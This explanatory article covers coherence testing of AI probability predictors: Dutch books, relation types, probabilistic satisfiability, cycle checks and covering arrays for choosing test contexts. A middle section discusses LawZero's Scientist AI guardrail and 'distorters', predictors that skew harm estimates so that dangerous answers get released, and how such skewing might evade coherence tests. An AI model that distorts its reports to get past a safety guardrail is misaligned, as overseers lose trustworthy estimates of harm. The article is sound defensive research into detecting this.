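# Choosing which linked queries to test when checking a predictive AI for incoherent answers

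## Linked queries and what a failed test shows

Coherence testing checks probabilities without waiting for the outcomes. A tester asks a forecaster several questions whose answers should be consistent under the rules of logic or probability, then checks whether they are. The theory goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. Researchers now apply it to AI systems that assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language, because nobody can yet score many of the answers these systems give.

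A *predictor* is a trained network that takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability, written Q(y|x), that y is true given x. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction from the safe-AI nonprofit LawZero, gives the example of a predictor that returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Nobody can check that answer today, and even rain on the day would be weak evidence about whether 0.05 was a good estimate. But a tester can also ask for the probability that it will not rain there that day. If the predictor returns 0.75, its answers are incoherent, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and these add up to 0.80.

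Those two queries form a *linked set*, a small group of queries whose true probabilities must satisfy a known relation. The set's *relation type* is the kind of relation involved, here negation. The *gap* is how far the answers are from satisfying the relation, here 0.20. Answers are *coherent* if a single probability distribution could produce all of them.

### A worked example

Let A be "the river floods this spring" and B be "the bridge closes this spring". In three separate sessions, a predictor gives P(A) = 0.3, P(B|A) = 0.5 (the probability that the bridge closes given that the river floods) and P(A and B) = 0.05. P(A and B) must equal P(A) × P(B|A), which is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the predictor's direct answer is 0.10 too low to match its other two.

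De Finetti's way of showing that such answers cannot stand together is to bet against them. Treat each answer as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar. A bettor buys a ticket on "A and B" for 5 cents and sells half a ticket on A for 15 cents. The bettor also sells a ticket on "B, given A" for 50 cents, with a full refund if there is no flood. Now run through the outcomes:

- No flood: the bettor refunds the 50 cents, keeps the 15, and has spent 5. Profit, 10 cents.
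- Flood and closure: the dollar from the joint ticket covers the dollar owed on the conditional one. The bettor took in 65 cents, spent 5 and owes 50 on the half ticket. Profit, 10 cents.
- Flood, no closure: the joint ticket and the conditional ticket both pay nothing, and the rest of the sum is the same. Profit, 10 cents.

The sure profit equals the gap. Gamblers call such a combination of bets a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to test fifteen language models, with a computer searching for the most profitable bets. They needed only the models' answers and the logic connecting the events, not a record of what later happened.

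So at least one of the three answers about the river is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Raising P(A and B) to 0.15 would make the answers consistent, as would cutting P(B|A) to about 0.17 or P(A) to 0.1, and the three numbers give no reason to prefer one of these changes. The tester does get a lower bound on the error. The direct answer of 0.05 and the product of 0.15 differ by 0.1, so at least one of them is off from the true probability of "A and B" by 0.05 or more.

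Real models differ in whether their direct or computed answers are more accurate. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current models for a probability directly, and also for the quantities needed to compute it, on problems with an exact known answer. On the items where Gemini 3.8 Flash had large gaps between the two answers, the computed one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. A tester who always trusted the same kind of answer would do badly on some of these models. In all seven, items with larger gaps also had larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

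### How large a gap counts

Networks rarely give exactly the same answer twice. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes an election model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next, which is no reason to reject the model. A tester therefore needs a *tolerance*, the largest gap that will be attributed to noise.

The tolerance depends on the scale. Plain subtraction gives a gap of 0.10 to a predictor that answers 0.5 and 0.6 on a negation pair, and also to one that answers 0.89 and 0.01. The second pair looks much worse to anyone who cares about rare events, since an answer of 0.01 in place of 0.11 understates a risk elevenfold. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic measure instead. Where a and b are two routes to the same probability, it is

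−2 ln( √(ab) + √((1−a)(1−b)) ).

The measure gives about 0.01 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. A set counts as failed if it scores 0.01 or higher, which is roughly the score when a forecaster gives the two parties in an election probabilities that add up to 110%. The river example scores about 0.03, so it clearly fails.

A fixed tolerance still doesn't distinguish gaps that vary with a question's wording from gaps that persist across wordings. Potash separated the two by asking some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of p/(1−p), on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%). GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, and the persistent part was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. Gemini's persistent part was 0.28, with an interval that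 excluded zero. Averaging repeated answers would remove much of GLM's gap but leave Gemini's in place. It therefore seems sensible to re-ask a failed set in other words before interpreting the failure.

### Ten relation types, and how little a pass proves

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters on ten relation types. The table's last column applies each formula to a predictor that answers 0.5 to every question.

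| Relation type | What the answers must satisfy | Does 0.5 throughout pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes |
| Paraphrase (A and B mean the same) | P(A) = P(B) | Yes |
| Consequence (A implies B) | P(A) ≤ P(B) | Yes |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Yes |
| And | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | Yes |
| Or | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) | Yes |
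| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | No |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | No |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) | Yes |

Some of these relations are equations, and others only set limits. The consequence relation only sets a limit, but testing it can still reveal incoherent answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecaster who gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. A candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so at least one of those probabilities is wrong. Expected evidence is the two-case version of the law of total probability, the relation that Potash tested.

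A predictor that has learned nothing passes the tests for seven of the ten relations. Testing the other three catches it, but no list of relations can catch every bad predictor. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster whose answers are perfectly coherent but useless because it is certain of one absurd outcome, such as every share price rising by exactly 150%.

Passing tests of one relation type is also poor evidence that a model will pass tests of another. Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's answers to remove violations of chosen relations, and found no reliable improvement on other relations or in accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports similarly uneven results after training a small model to forecast. The model's violations of the "and" relation fell by 75% on the betting measure, while its violations of negation rose by 46%.

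Among ordinary models, coherence and accuracy tend to go together. Across the fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Good results on sets of linked queries are therefore some evidence that a model is accurate, if nobody has tuned it to pass them. They are much weaker evidence when the worry is that the predictor's errors serve a purpose.

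### The Scientist AI design

That worry is central to a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, mostly at LawZero. Their paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a system called Scientist AI, built around a predictor that is supposed to have no goals. The predictor's answers are meant to match a Bayesian posterior. To compute one, you start with a broad spread of belief over possible explanations of the world, shift weight towards those that best account for a fixed body of data, and read off the probability of any statement from the result. The training objective reaches zero only when the predictor matches this posterior on every query.

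Two further rules are meant to keep the predictor from developing goals. The training data separate "X is true" from "someone claimed X", so that the predictor learns to explain human writing and is less likely to imitate it. Training also never rewards an answer for its effects. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who forecasts that his own team will lose and then makes the forecast accurate by throwing the match.

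A guardrail sits between the predictor and the outside world. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail queries the predictor for the probability of a designated harm if the answer is released, and the probability if the system stays silent. If release raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure leads to harm, and the user gets no prediction.

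The guardrail is only as good as the harm estimates behind it, and these come from the same predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, deploying it raises the risk of the harm by more than the designers allow. They restrict their claim to harms that no single bad answer could bring about. To cause one, they argue, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries (ten thousand of them, in their own illustration). Their theorem then bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor by the product of two quantities:

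- the largest share of dangerous predictors to be found among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss
- the factor by which training can increase that share.

They expect the first quantity to be tiny because coordination rarely arises by chance. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares it to winning at Go with random moves. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes a hundred good moves, the odds are 1 in 10^200. But training does not pick networks at random, so the second quantity is also needed. It should be small because nothing in the training signal points towards harm.

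The theorem is a few lines of algebra, and the case depends mainly on the two quantities being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but offer no measurements. They add that experiments could refute the first claim but could not certify it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover misuse or honest one-off mistakes.

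### Looking for a distorter

This design is meant to exclude *distorters*, which are predictors that shift some answers away from their best estimates in order to bring about an outcome. Bengio's example is a predictor whose biased forecasts lead engineers to give it more computing power. A predictor that is wrong because it has too little data is not a distorter, however inaccurate its answers are.

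Linked queries are a natural place to look for incoherence because a false answer must fit with the answers to related questions. Suppose a predictor's best estimates are a 0.4 chance that the user makes a toxin if some instructions are released, and a 0.5 chance that the toxin leads to serious harm if it is made. The chance of serious harm after release is then at least 0.20. A predictor that distorts its answers to get the instructions released might tell the guardrail 0.01 instead. If it answers the other two questions honestly, a tester who asks them will find a gap of at least 0.19 between the reported chance of harm and the chance those answers imply. The predictor can close this gap by also lowering the chance that the user makes the toxin to 0.02, but it must then distort its answers about whether the procedure works and how easily people get the ingredients wherever they conflict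 with that figure, or leave another gap.

Bengio and colleagues make a version of this argument. They expect that staying coherent while steering towards a harm would conflict with the constraints that paraphrase, entailment and contradiction impose, and that the training objective would penalise the conflict. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, likewise expect goals to be harder to hide in a system that has to spell out its causal reasoning. Both expectations concern a system still under development. Bengio and colleagues leave open the possibility that a process inside the network gives generally coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety, and a perfectly coherent but biased predictor would pass every test of this kind.

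A failed test doesn't by itself show that a model has a hidden purpose, since models without one fail constantly. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt could raise incoherence tenfold. A run of gaps on harm-related queries that all lean towards "safe" would look more like distortion. Potash found little of that one-sidedness on ordinary questions. The persistent gaps mostly varied from item to item, and the small leans that remained differed in direction between models.

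A tester has to ask the right queries to see such a pattern. Andrews and Sarkar note that, on their measure, adding events to a test never reduces the incoherence found, and they did find more when they added questions linking two stocks to questions about each stock alone. But Potash needed 1,590 queries per model to cover 95 items, which cost about $70 for the most expensive model, and even a modest list of statements can produce far more linked sets than that. A tester who can ask only a few sets therefore has to choose which ones.

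## How many linked sets there are and which small ones suffice

Each statement a tester adds to a list creates many new linked sets. A list of 1,000 yes-or-no statements contains 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion groups of four. The most expensive model in Potash's experiment cost roughly 4.4 cents per query. At that price, asking one question about every pair would cost about $22,000, one about every triple $7.3 million, and one about every group of four $1.8 billion. These estimates are low because most relation types need several queries.

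Which small sets matter depends on what coherence requires of the whole list, which is usually described using possible worlds. A *world* settles every statement as true or false, so n statements give up to 2^n worlds, or about 10^301 for 1,000 statements. *Probabilistic Logic* (Nilsson, 1986) defines the probability of a statement as the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Logic usually rules out some worlds. Of the eight combinations of true and false for the statements A, B and "if A then B", only four are possible. For instance, B cannot be false while the other two are true.

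In these terms, answers are coherent if some probability distribution over the worlds reproduces them. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) opens with a small incoherent example in which A has probability 0.8, B has 0.3 and "if A then B" has 0.6. The third statement is true only when A is false or B is true. Those events have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, so the third answer can be at most 0.5. Any two of the three answers would be coherent without the other.

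### Checking a whole list at once

In computer science, *probabilistic satisfiability* is the general problem of deciding whether the probabilities assigned to a list of statements are coherent. It is a linear program with one unknown for each world's probability and one equation for each answer. Computers routinely solve linear programs, but this one can have 2^n unknowns. Nilsson warned that realistic cases are usually much too large to solve directly.

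Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. If a list of m answers is coherent, some distribution over at most m + 1 worlds reproduces it. For 1,000 answers, 1,001 worlds are enough, and anyone who has them can check the sums quickly. But finding those worlds is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The proof turns a colouring puzzle into a list of probabilities. The puzzle is to colour each point of a network red, green or blue so that no two connected points match. Each point gets three statements ("this point is red" and so on), each with probability 1/3. The rules that no point has two colours and that connected points differ get probability 1. The list is coherent exactly when a colouring exists. Each rule involves only two statements, so the problem stays hard even if a tester uses only relations between two statements. Georgakopoulos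 and colleagues also show that lists of conditional probabilities are just as hard to check.

So no program can quickly judge every list of a thousand answers unless P = NP (that is, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly). Typical lists may still be easy. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, describes a solver that starts with a few worlds and keeps adding one that improves the fit, so it never has to write out all 2^n. It isn't guaranteed to avoid an exponential number of steps. But Finger and De Bona, in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (a different paper from the 1988 one), found a phase transition when they tested two solvers, one of this kind and one that translates the list into ordinary true-or-false logic. In problems that behave this way, lists go from mostly coherent to mostly incoherent as constraints are added, and the slow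 cases cluster in between.

Small sets avoid this difficulty. Ten statements have at most 1,024 worlds, which a laptop can check exactly. Small sets also make failures easier to prove. Proving a failure with a Dutch book means confirming that its bets win in every world. Even though a Dutch book against a long list of statements needs only a few bets, no known method can confirm this quickly for every list. With three statements, anyone can check the eight worlds by hand.

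*Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) covers versions of the problem that are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because their formulas can multiply unknown probabilities together. A tester rarely meets these versions, since the predictor supplies numbers. For example, if it answers 0.5 for the probability of B given A, the conditional relation becomes the linear equation P(A and B) = 0.5 × P(A).

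Noise is a more practical problem, because an exact check would reject almost any long list of real answers. Nilsson suggested repairing an incoherent list by replacing it with a nearby coherent one. A tester can use the distance between the two lists as the gap for the whole list and compare it with a tolerance.

### Small checks that all pass

Suppose that three councillors, A, B and C, will each vote for or against a flood barrier. A predictor gives each of them a 0.5 chance of voting for it, and gives each pair a 0.9 chance of voting differently. Each pair's probabilities are coherent on their own. A and B, for example, could split one way with probability 0.45, split the other way with probability 0.45, and agree with probability 0.1. But because there are only two ways to vote, either none of the three pairs differ or exactly two do. The three probabilities of voting differently can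 therefore sum to at most 2, and here they sum to 2.7.

A tester who ran every negation, "and" and "or" check on these pairs would find no gap. Any two of the 0.9 answers are also coherent together, but they imply that the remaining pair differs with probability at most 0.2. The third answer exceeds that limit by 0.7, so at least one of the three answers is wrong by at least 0.23.

The pattern can be harder to spot in ordinary prose. Finger describes a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, and who finds each gene in 60% of patients. Any two of these figures fit the theory, but all three together do not, because they give an average of 1.8 genes per patient and the theory requires at least two.

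Longer loops allow even larger groups of answers to pass. In a loop of m statements, A1 to Am, the tester asks about each neighbouring pair. The predictor is certain that A1 and A2 are both true or both false, and likewise A2 and A3, and so on up to Am. It is also certain that Am and A1 differ. No world fits all m answers, because A1 would have to differ from itself. But any m − 1 of them fit some world, so a tester who checked every group of m − 1 answers would find no incoherence.

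The same thing happens when the predictor is less than certain. In any world at least one of the m answers is false, so their probabilities can sum to at most m − 1. If the predictor gives every answer the same probability, the answers become incoherent once that probability exceeds 1 − 1/m. With ten statements, ten answers of 0.95 sum to 9.5, which is over the limit of 9. Any nine of them are still coherent, because they form a chain. We can build a distribution that fits them by tossing a coin for the statement at one end, then settling each next statement from its neighbour with the probability that the predictor gave.

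The sum can exceed its limit by at most 1, however long the cycle. If noise can shift each answer by 0.05, it could account for the largest possible excess in a cycle of 20. The answers in a long cycle also pass the test unless nearly all of them are close to certain. With 100 statements, the average has to be above 0.99 to fail. Short cycles are therefore better for testing moderate probabilities.

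Araújo, Quintino and colleagues (2012), in *All noncontextuality inequalities for the n-cycle scenario*, found all the conditions that answers about a single cycle of m statements must meet. The problem arises in physics because quantum experiments can measure some pairs of properties together but not others. Each condition comes from assigning "same" or "differ" to every pair in the cycle, with an odd number of "differ". The chosen events can't all happen, so their probabilities must sum to at most m − 1. If the answers satisfy this for all 2^(m−1) choices, and each pair's answers are possible by themselves, then one distribution fits the whole cycle. George Boole had solved the case of three statements in 1862 and Arthur Fine the case of four in 1982, as *Quantum realism and quantum surrealism* (2012) recounts.

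A tester can cover all 2^(m−1) conditions on a cycle by checking only one. To find it, the tester chooses the likelier event for each pair and, if that gives an even number of "differ", switches the pair whose answer is closest to 0.5. No other permitted choice has a larger sum, so a cycle that passes this check passes them all.

### When agreement on the overlaps is enough

The councillor questions run in a loop, from A to B to C and back to A. Without the last question, there would be no incoherence to find. Suppose a predictor gives a full distribution over each of several groups of statements, and the distributions agree wherever the groups overlap. If the groups form no cycle, one joint distribution always fits them all. The mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev proved this general result in 1962, and the review *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) explains it as a way of gluing the distributions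 together.

Here is the gluing step for two groups. One covers "the river floods" and "the bridge closes", and the other covers "the bridge closes" and "the school closes". Both give the bridge a 0.2 chance of closing. The first gives 0.15 for flood and bridge together, and the second gives 0.1 for bridge and school together. The probability of all three is then

0.15 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.075.

Doing the same for the other seven worlds gives a distribution that reproduces both groups. It assumes that once we know about the bridge, also knowing about the flood doesn't change the probabilities for the school. That may be false, but coherence only requires that some distribution fits.

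The proof in *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) glues more groups by adding them one at a time. All the statements a new group shares with earlier groups must lie inside a single one of those groups. If the groups can be ordered this way, they form no cycle and the theorem applies to them. The councillors' pairs cannot be ordered this way. After A–B and B–C, the pair C–A shares both its members with earlier pairs, but neither earlier pair contains both.

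A tester can remove a cycle by asking about a larger group. If the AI gives a full distribution over the votes of A, B and C together, the three pairs can no longer conflict. That takes seven numbers, and a group of k statements takes 2^k − 1. Larger webs don't always have to be merged into a single group. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) states the theorem using a diagram with a line between any two statements that share a group. A joint distribution always exists if every loop of four or more statements has a line between two statements that aren't adjacent in the loop, and the tester has a distribution over every cluster whose members are all joined to one another.

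The same theorem underlies the junction tree, a standard tool in expert systems (programs that reason from linked probabilities). A junction tree arranges groups of variables in a tree so that a program can calculate within one group at a time, without a table of all 2^n worlds. In 1983, Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved a version of the theorem for database tables, apparently without knowing of Vorob'ev's work. They showed that tables that agree on their shared columns are guaranteed to come from one larger table exactly when, again, there are no cycles.

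*Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) proves a single theorem that covers both the probability and the database versions. The theorem also includes the converse, that for every arrangement of groups containing a cycle, some set of answers agrees on all the overlaps but has no joint distribution. So checks of single groups and their overlaps can miss incoherence only when the arrangement contains a cycle.

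Those checks are still necessary. If a predictor gives the bridge a 0.2 chance of closing when the question mentions the river but a 0.3 chance when it mentions the school, the gluing fails at the first step.

### Spending tests on cycles

A tester should check the groups and their overlaps first, then use the remaining queries on cycles. The number of cycles depends on how the tester places the pairs. Connecting 1,000 statements without a cycle takes 999 pairs, and each additional pair adds one independent cycle (a cycle that is not just a combination of others). So 2,000 pairs connecting 1,000 statements give 1,001 independent cycles. The same number of pairs among 64 statements gives 1,937, while 2,000 pairs with no statements in common give none. Packing the pairs into fewer statements gives more chances to find a contradiction but covers fewer subjects.

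All the questions in a cycle must use the same context. The probability of a bridge closure given a storm report doesn't have to be consistent with the probability of a flood given a dry forecast. If the context changes partway round the cycle, a gap may reflect only the different evidence.

Checking every cycle isn't always enough either. Suppose there are five councillors and the predictor gives each pair a 2/3 chance of voting differently. Every cycle passes, and so does every group of four, because four councillors can split two against two, which makes four of their six pairs differ. But the most even split of five councillors is three against two, which makes only six of the ten pairs differ. The average chance across the pairs therefore can't exceed 0.6, so the full group fails. If the predictor gives 0.55 for every pair in a larger council, every group of ten passes and every group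 of eleven fails. *Quantum nonclassicality as a marginal problem* (2026) makes the same point about physics experiments, where conditions on every group of four may not suffice once there are more measurement settings.

When a tester has asked about nearly every pair in a group of statements, it makes sense to check the whole group together, which takes a larger linear program but no new queries. Elsewhere, short cycles are a better use of the budget, and algorithms exist to find the cycles whose constraints the answers violate most.

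### Covering the contexts

A predictor's answers also depend on the context x. It might be coherent in almost every context and fail only when the user is anonymous and the conversation is in French. If a context consists of 1,000 yes-or-no conditions, there are again 2^1000 possible contexts.

Software engineers have the same problem with settings and inputs, and one of their methods is *t-way coverage*. A set of tests has this property if every combination of values of any t conditions appears in at least one test. Engineers call such a set a *covering array*. With three on-off switches, four tests give 2-way coverage: one with all switches off, and one for each pair of switches with only that pair on. For any two switches, all four combinations of their positions appear.

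The savings grow with the number of conditions, because each test covers many combinations at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives 13 tests that cover every 3-way combination of ten switches. For 34 switches, which have 17 billion possible settings, 33 tests cover every 3-way combination.

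Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, give a short argument for how many tests are enough in general. For yes-or-no conditions it goes like this:

1. Build each context by tossing a fair coin for every condition. A particular combination of t values appears in a given context with probability 1/2^t.
2. The chance that N contexts all miss it is (1 − 1/2^t)^N.
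3. With k conditions there are C(k,t) × 2^t combinations to cover, where C(k,t) is the number of ways to choose t conditions from k. The expected number missed is C(k,t) × 2^t × (1 − 1/2^t)^N.
4. If that expected number is below 1, some set of N contexts misses none, because the number missed is always whole and can't be at least 1 in every case.

Solving for N gives

N > ln( C(k,t) × 2^t ) / −ln( 1 − 1/2^t ).

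For 1,000 conditions the formula gives:

| t | Combinations to cover | Contexts that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 million | 51 |
| 3 | 1.3 billion | 158 |
| 6 | 8.8 × 10^16 | about 2,480 |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10^26 | about 62,300 |
| 20 | 3.6 × 10^47 | about 115 million |

Adding conditions requires few extra contexts. For t = 3, going from 1,000 to 2,000 conditions raises the number of contexts from 158 to 173. Raising t requires many more, because each extra condition in the combination more than doubles the number of contexts.

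These figures are upper limits, and smaller arrays often exist. For t = 2, mathematicians know the exact minimum, which is 14 contexts for 1,000 conditions, compared with 51 in the table. Sarkar and Colbourn also improve the bound by stopping the random stage early and then adding one context for each combination still missing. This lowers the figure for t = 6 to about 2,280.

Coin tosses work nearly as well and need no special software. With 158 contexts, the expected number of missed triples is about 0.9, so a random draw may well miss one. With 35 more contexts, that number falls below 0.01, and a draw covers every triple more than 99% of the time.

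The table gives the number of contexts, and the tester has to ask at least one linked set in each. At Potash's highest price, asking one set of three queries in every context would cost about $21 for t = 3, $330 for t = 6 and $15 million for t = 20. This would still miss a failure that affects only statements outside that set.

### The evidence for small t

Testers who stop at small t rely on data about ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven failed only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes, that failure would need two conditions. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei later published these results alongside those for other systems. The table gives the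 percentage of failures that needed the stated number of conditions or fewer.

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

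No failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also looked at 3,045 vulnerabilities that let an attacker knock a service offline, and one condition was enough to trigger 93% of them. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering all 4-way to 6-way combinations, but adds that this can't guarantee finding every defect.

NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls came with enough detail to count the conditions, and researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance system. More reports of this kind also wouldn't remove the selection effect, because a failure that needs twenty conditions at once may never have happened, and so never been reported.

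A bigger doubt is whether the pattern applies to trained networks at all. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that it may arise because programs rarely branch on many variables at once. In 7,685 branching expressions from aircraft software, 74% involved a single variable and 99% involved four or fewer. A network's answer comes instead from arithmetic that can mix every word of the context. Ordinary bugs are also accidents, whereas a distorter might respond only to several conditions at once because such a trigger is hard to find.

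Researchers have nevertheless begun to use these methods on AI systems. *TestifAI* (2026) describes 2-way coverage of distortions to a network's input, and notes that this assumes most failures involve only a few distortions. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reviews methods that cover combinations of image labels or of neurons inside the network, and warns that covering neurons can take a lot of computation on large models. Neuron coverage may also be a poor target, since later evaluations found that raising it doesn't necessarily help find defects, according to *M$^3$-Test* (2026).

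The closest work to safety testing is *RACC* (2026), which measures how well a set of prompts covers harmful concepts and their combinations in a language model. Adding jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) clearly raised the coverage scores, while adding irrelevant harmless prompts hardly changed them (a rise of 0.76% on one measure). So the scores depend on the content of the prompts and not just their number. None of this work counts how many conditions it takes to make a predictor's probabilities incoherent, which a tester would need to know to choose t.

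### Where language doesn't fit the method

A covering array requires conditions that the tester can set independently, but in language many combinations make no sense. For example, a context can't describe its user both as a practising surgeon and as someone with no medical training. Suppose that a list of 1,000 conditions contains 20 separate pairs that can't both be true. If a coin toss decides whether each condition is true, the resulting context avoids all 20 conflicts with probability (3/4)^20, or about 0.3%.

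Software testers handle this by listing the forbidden combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with two choices of three options each, two choices of two options each and one forbidden combination, where nine tests give 2-way coverage. Existing tools build such test sets if the tester supplies the list. When the conditions are in ordinary language, someone has to write that list, and many conflicts are a matter of degree. A tester who forbids every odd combination will leave out some that are rare but real.

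The linked sets also depend on which combinations of statements are impossible. If a tester misses that one statement implies another, they will treat some impossible combinations as possible, and conflicting answers will pass. If they assume an implication that doesn't hold, a coherent predictor will fail.

How the tester divides a context into conditions also matters. *M$^3$-Test* applies covering arrays to a system that answers questions about images, altering both the image and the question. Suppose there are 20 versions of each, made from five kinds of alteration at four strengths. If the tester treats "image version" and "question version" as two conditions, 2-way coverage requires all 400 combinations. If kind and strength are separate conditions, 25 tests are enough. Both sets count as 2-way coverage, but the 25 tests would miss most failures that occur only when a particular image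 version is paired with a particular question version.

Something similar happens when one condition stands for many wordings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo note that testers must sort continuous inputs into classes and assume that everything in a class behaves alike. "The user mentions a medical problem" is a class with endless members, and Andrews and Sarkar's finding that irrelevant details can raise incoherence tenfold suggests that they don't all behave alike. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also caution that the method may work less well for software whose failures depend on a sequence of events, such as the turns of a conversation.

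A tester can at least concentrate on the conditions that seem most likely to matter. *Upper bounds on the sizes of variable strength covering arrays* (Moura, Raaphorst and Stevens, 2019) studies arrays that need full coverage only on chosen groups of conditions. For example, if ten yes-or-no conditions describe who is asking, what they want and whether the exchange looks like a test, 1,024 contexts can include every combination of those ten. If the tester sets the other 990 conditions by coin toss, the same contexts will almost certainly cover every 4-way combination of all 1,000 conditions.

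These guarantees apply only to conditions the tester has listed. A program has a fixed set of settings, but a passage of text has many features that nobody thought to list, such as its length, its tone or the year it seems to have been written. If every test context shares one of these features and real contexts don't, the tests can cover every listed combination and still miss a failure that occurs only in real use.

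## Building a pool of candidate sets from statements in ordinary language

In the examples so far, the relations between statements were given. With statements in ordinary language, someone has to notice that "the home team wins by two goals" implies "the home team wins", and nobody can do this for every pair of statements that users might put to a predictor. No list could be complete anyway, because anyone can make a new statement by joining two old ones. A tester therefore works from a *pool*, a finite collection of linked sets that people or programs have already written down. A set missing from the pool won't be tested, however well the tester chooses from the rest.

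### From single questions to linked sets

Paleka and colleagues built their pool in 2024 with the models of that year, but their steps still make a good template. They began with single questions from three sources:

- Forecasting websites. They collected over 500 questions from Metaculus and Manifold that had settled between May and August 2024, and kept 242.
- News. Language models turned articles from July and August 2024 into 2,621 questions with known answers. News mostly reports things that happened, so most of these answers would have been "yes". To correct for this, GPT-4o also wrote variants about other places or subjects, such as a Nevada version of a question about an abortion referendum in Colorado.
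- A language model alone. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions about events up to 2028, prompted by tags such as "Brazil" and "NBA".

GPT-4o then removed questions that were vague or whose titles didn't match their detailed terms. Such mismatches are easy to miss. One of the paper's own sample questions asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its terms accept a landing up to 31 December 2030.

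Next, GPT-4o turned the questions into linked sets. A negation pair needs only one original question, but relations such as "and" and "or" need two. The wording "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to pick one, so the instructions suggested asking whether either of two listed events will occur.

Most pairs of questions are unrelated. To avoid combinations such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice production, Paleka and colleagues had a language model score 2,000 combinations from 0 to 10 for relevance. They kept the top 200 for each relation type.

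In the last step, another call to a language model rejected sets whose claimed relation didn't hold. The instructions for the consequence relation include a near miss that the model should reject. If at least half the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, it doesn't follow that Asia has at least 3 billion residents. Half of today's 8 billion is 4 billion, but the inference assumes a figure for the world's population in 2050.

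### Which relation types tracked accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested fifteen forecasters on the pool, made from eight language models with and without written reasoning. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-preview. Except for o1-preview, each forecaster answered 200 sets built from website questions and 300 built from news questions for each of the ten relation types, a total of 5,000 sets per forecaster. o1-preview answered only 50 sets per type because of its cost.

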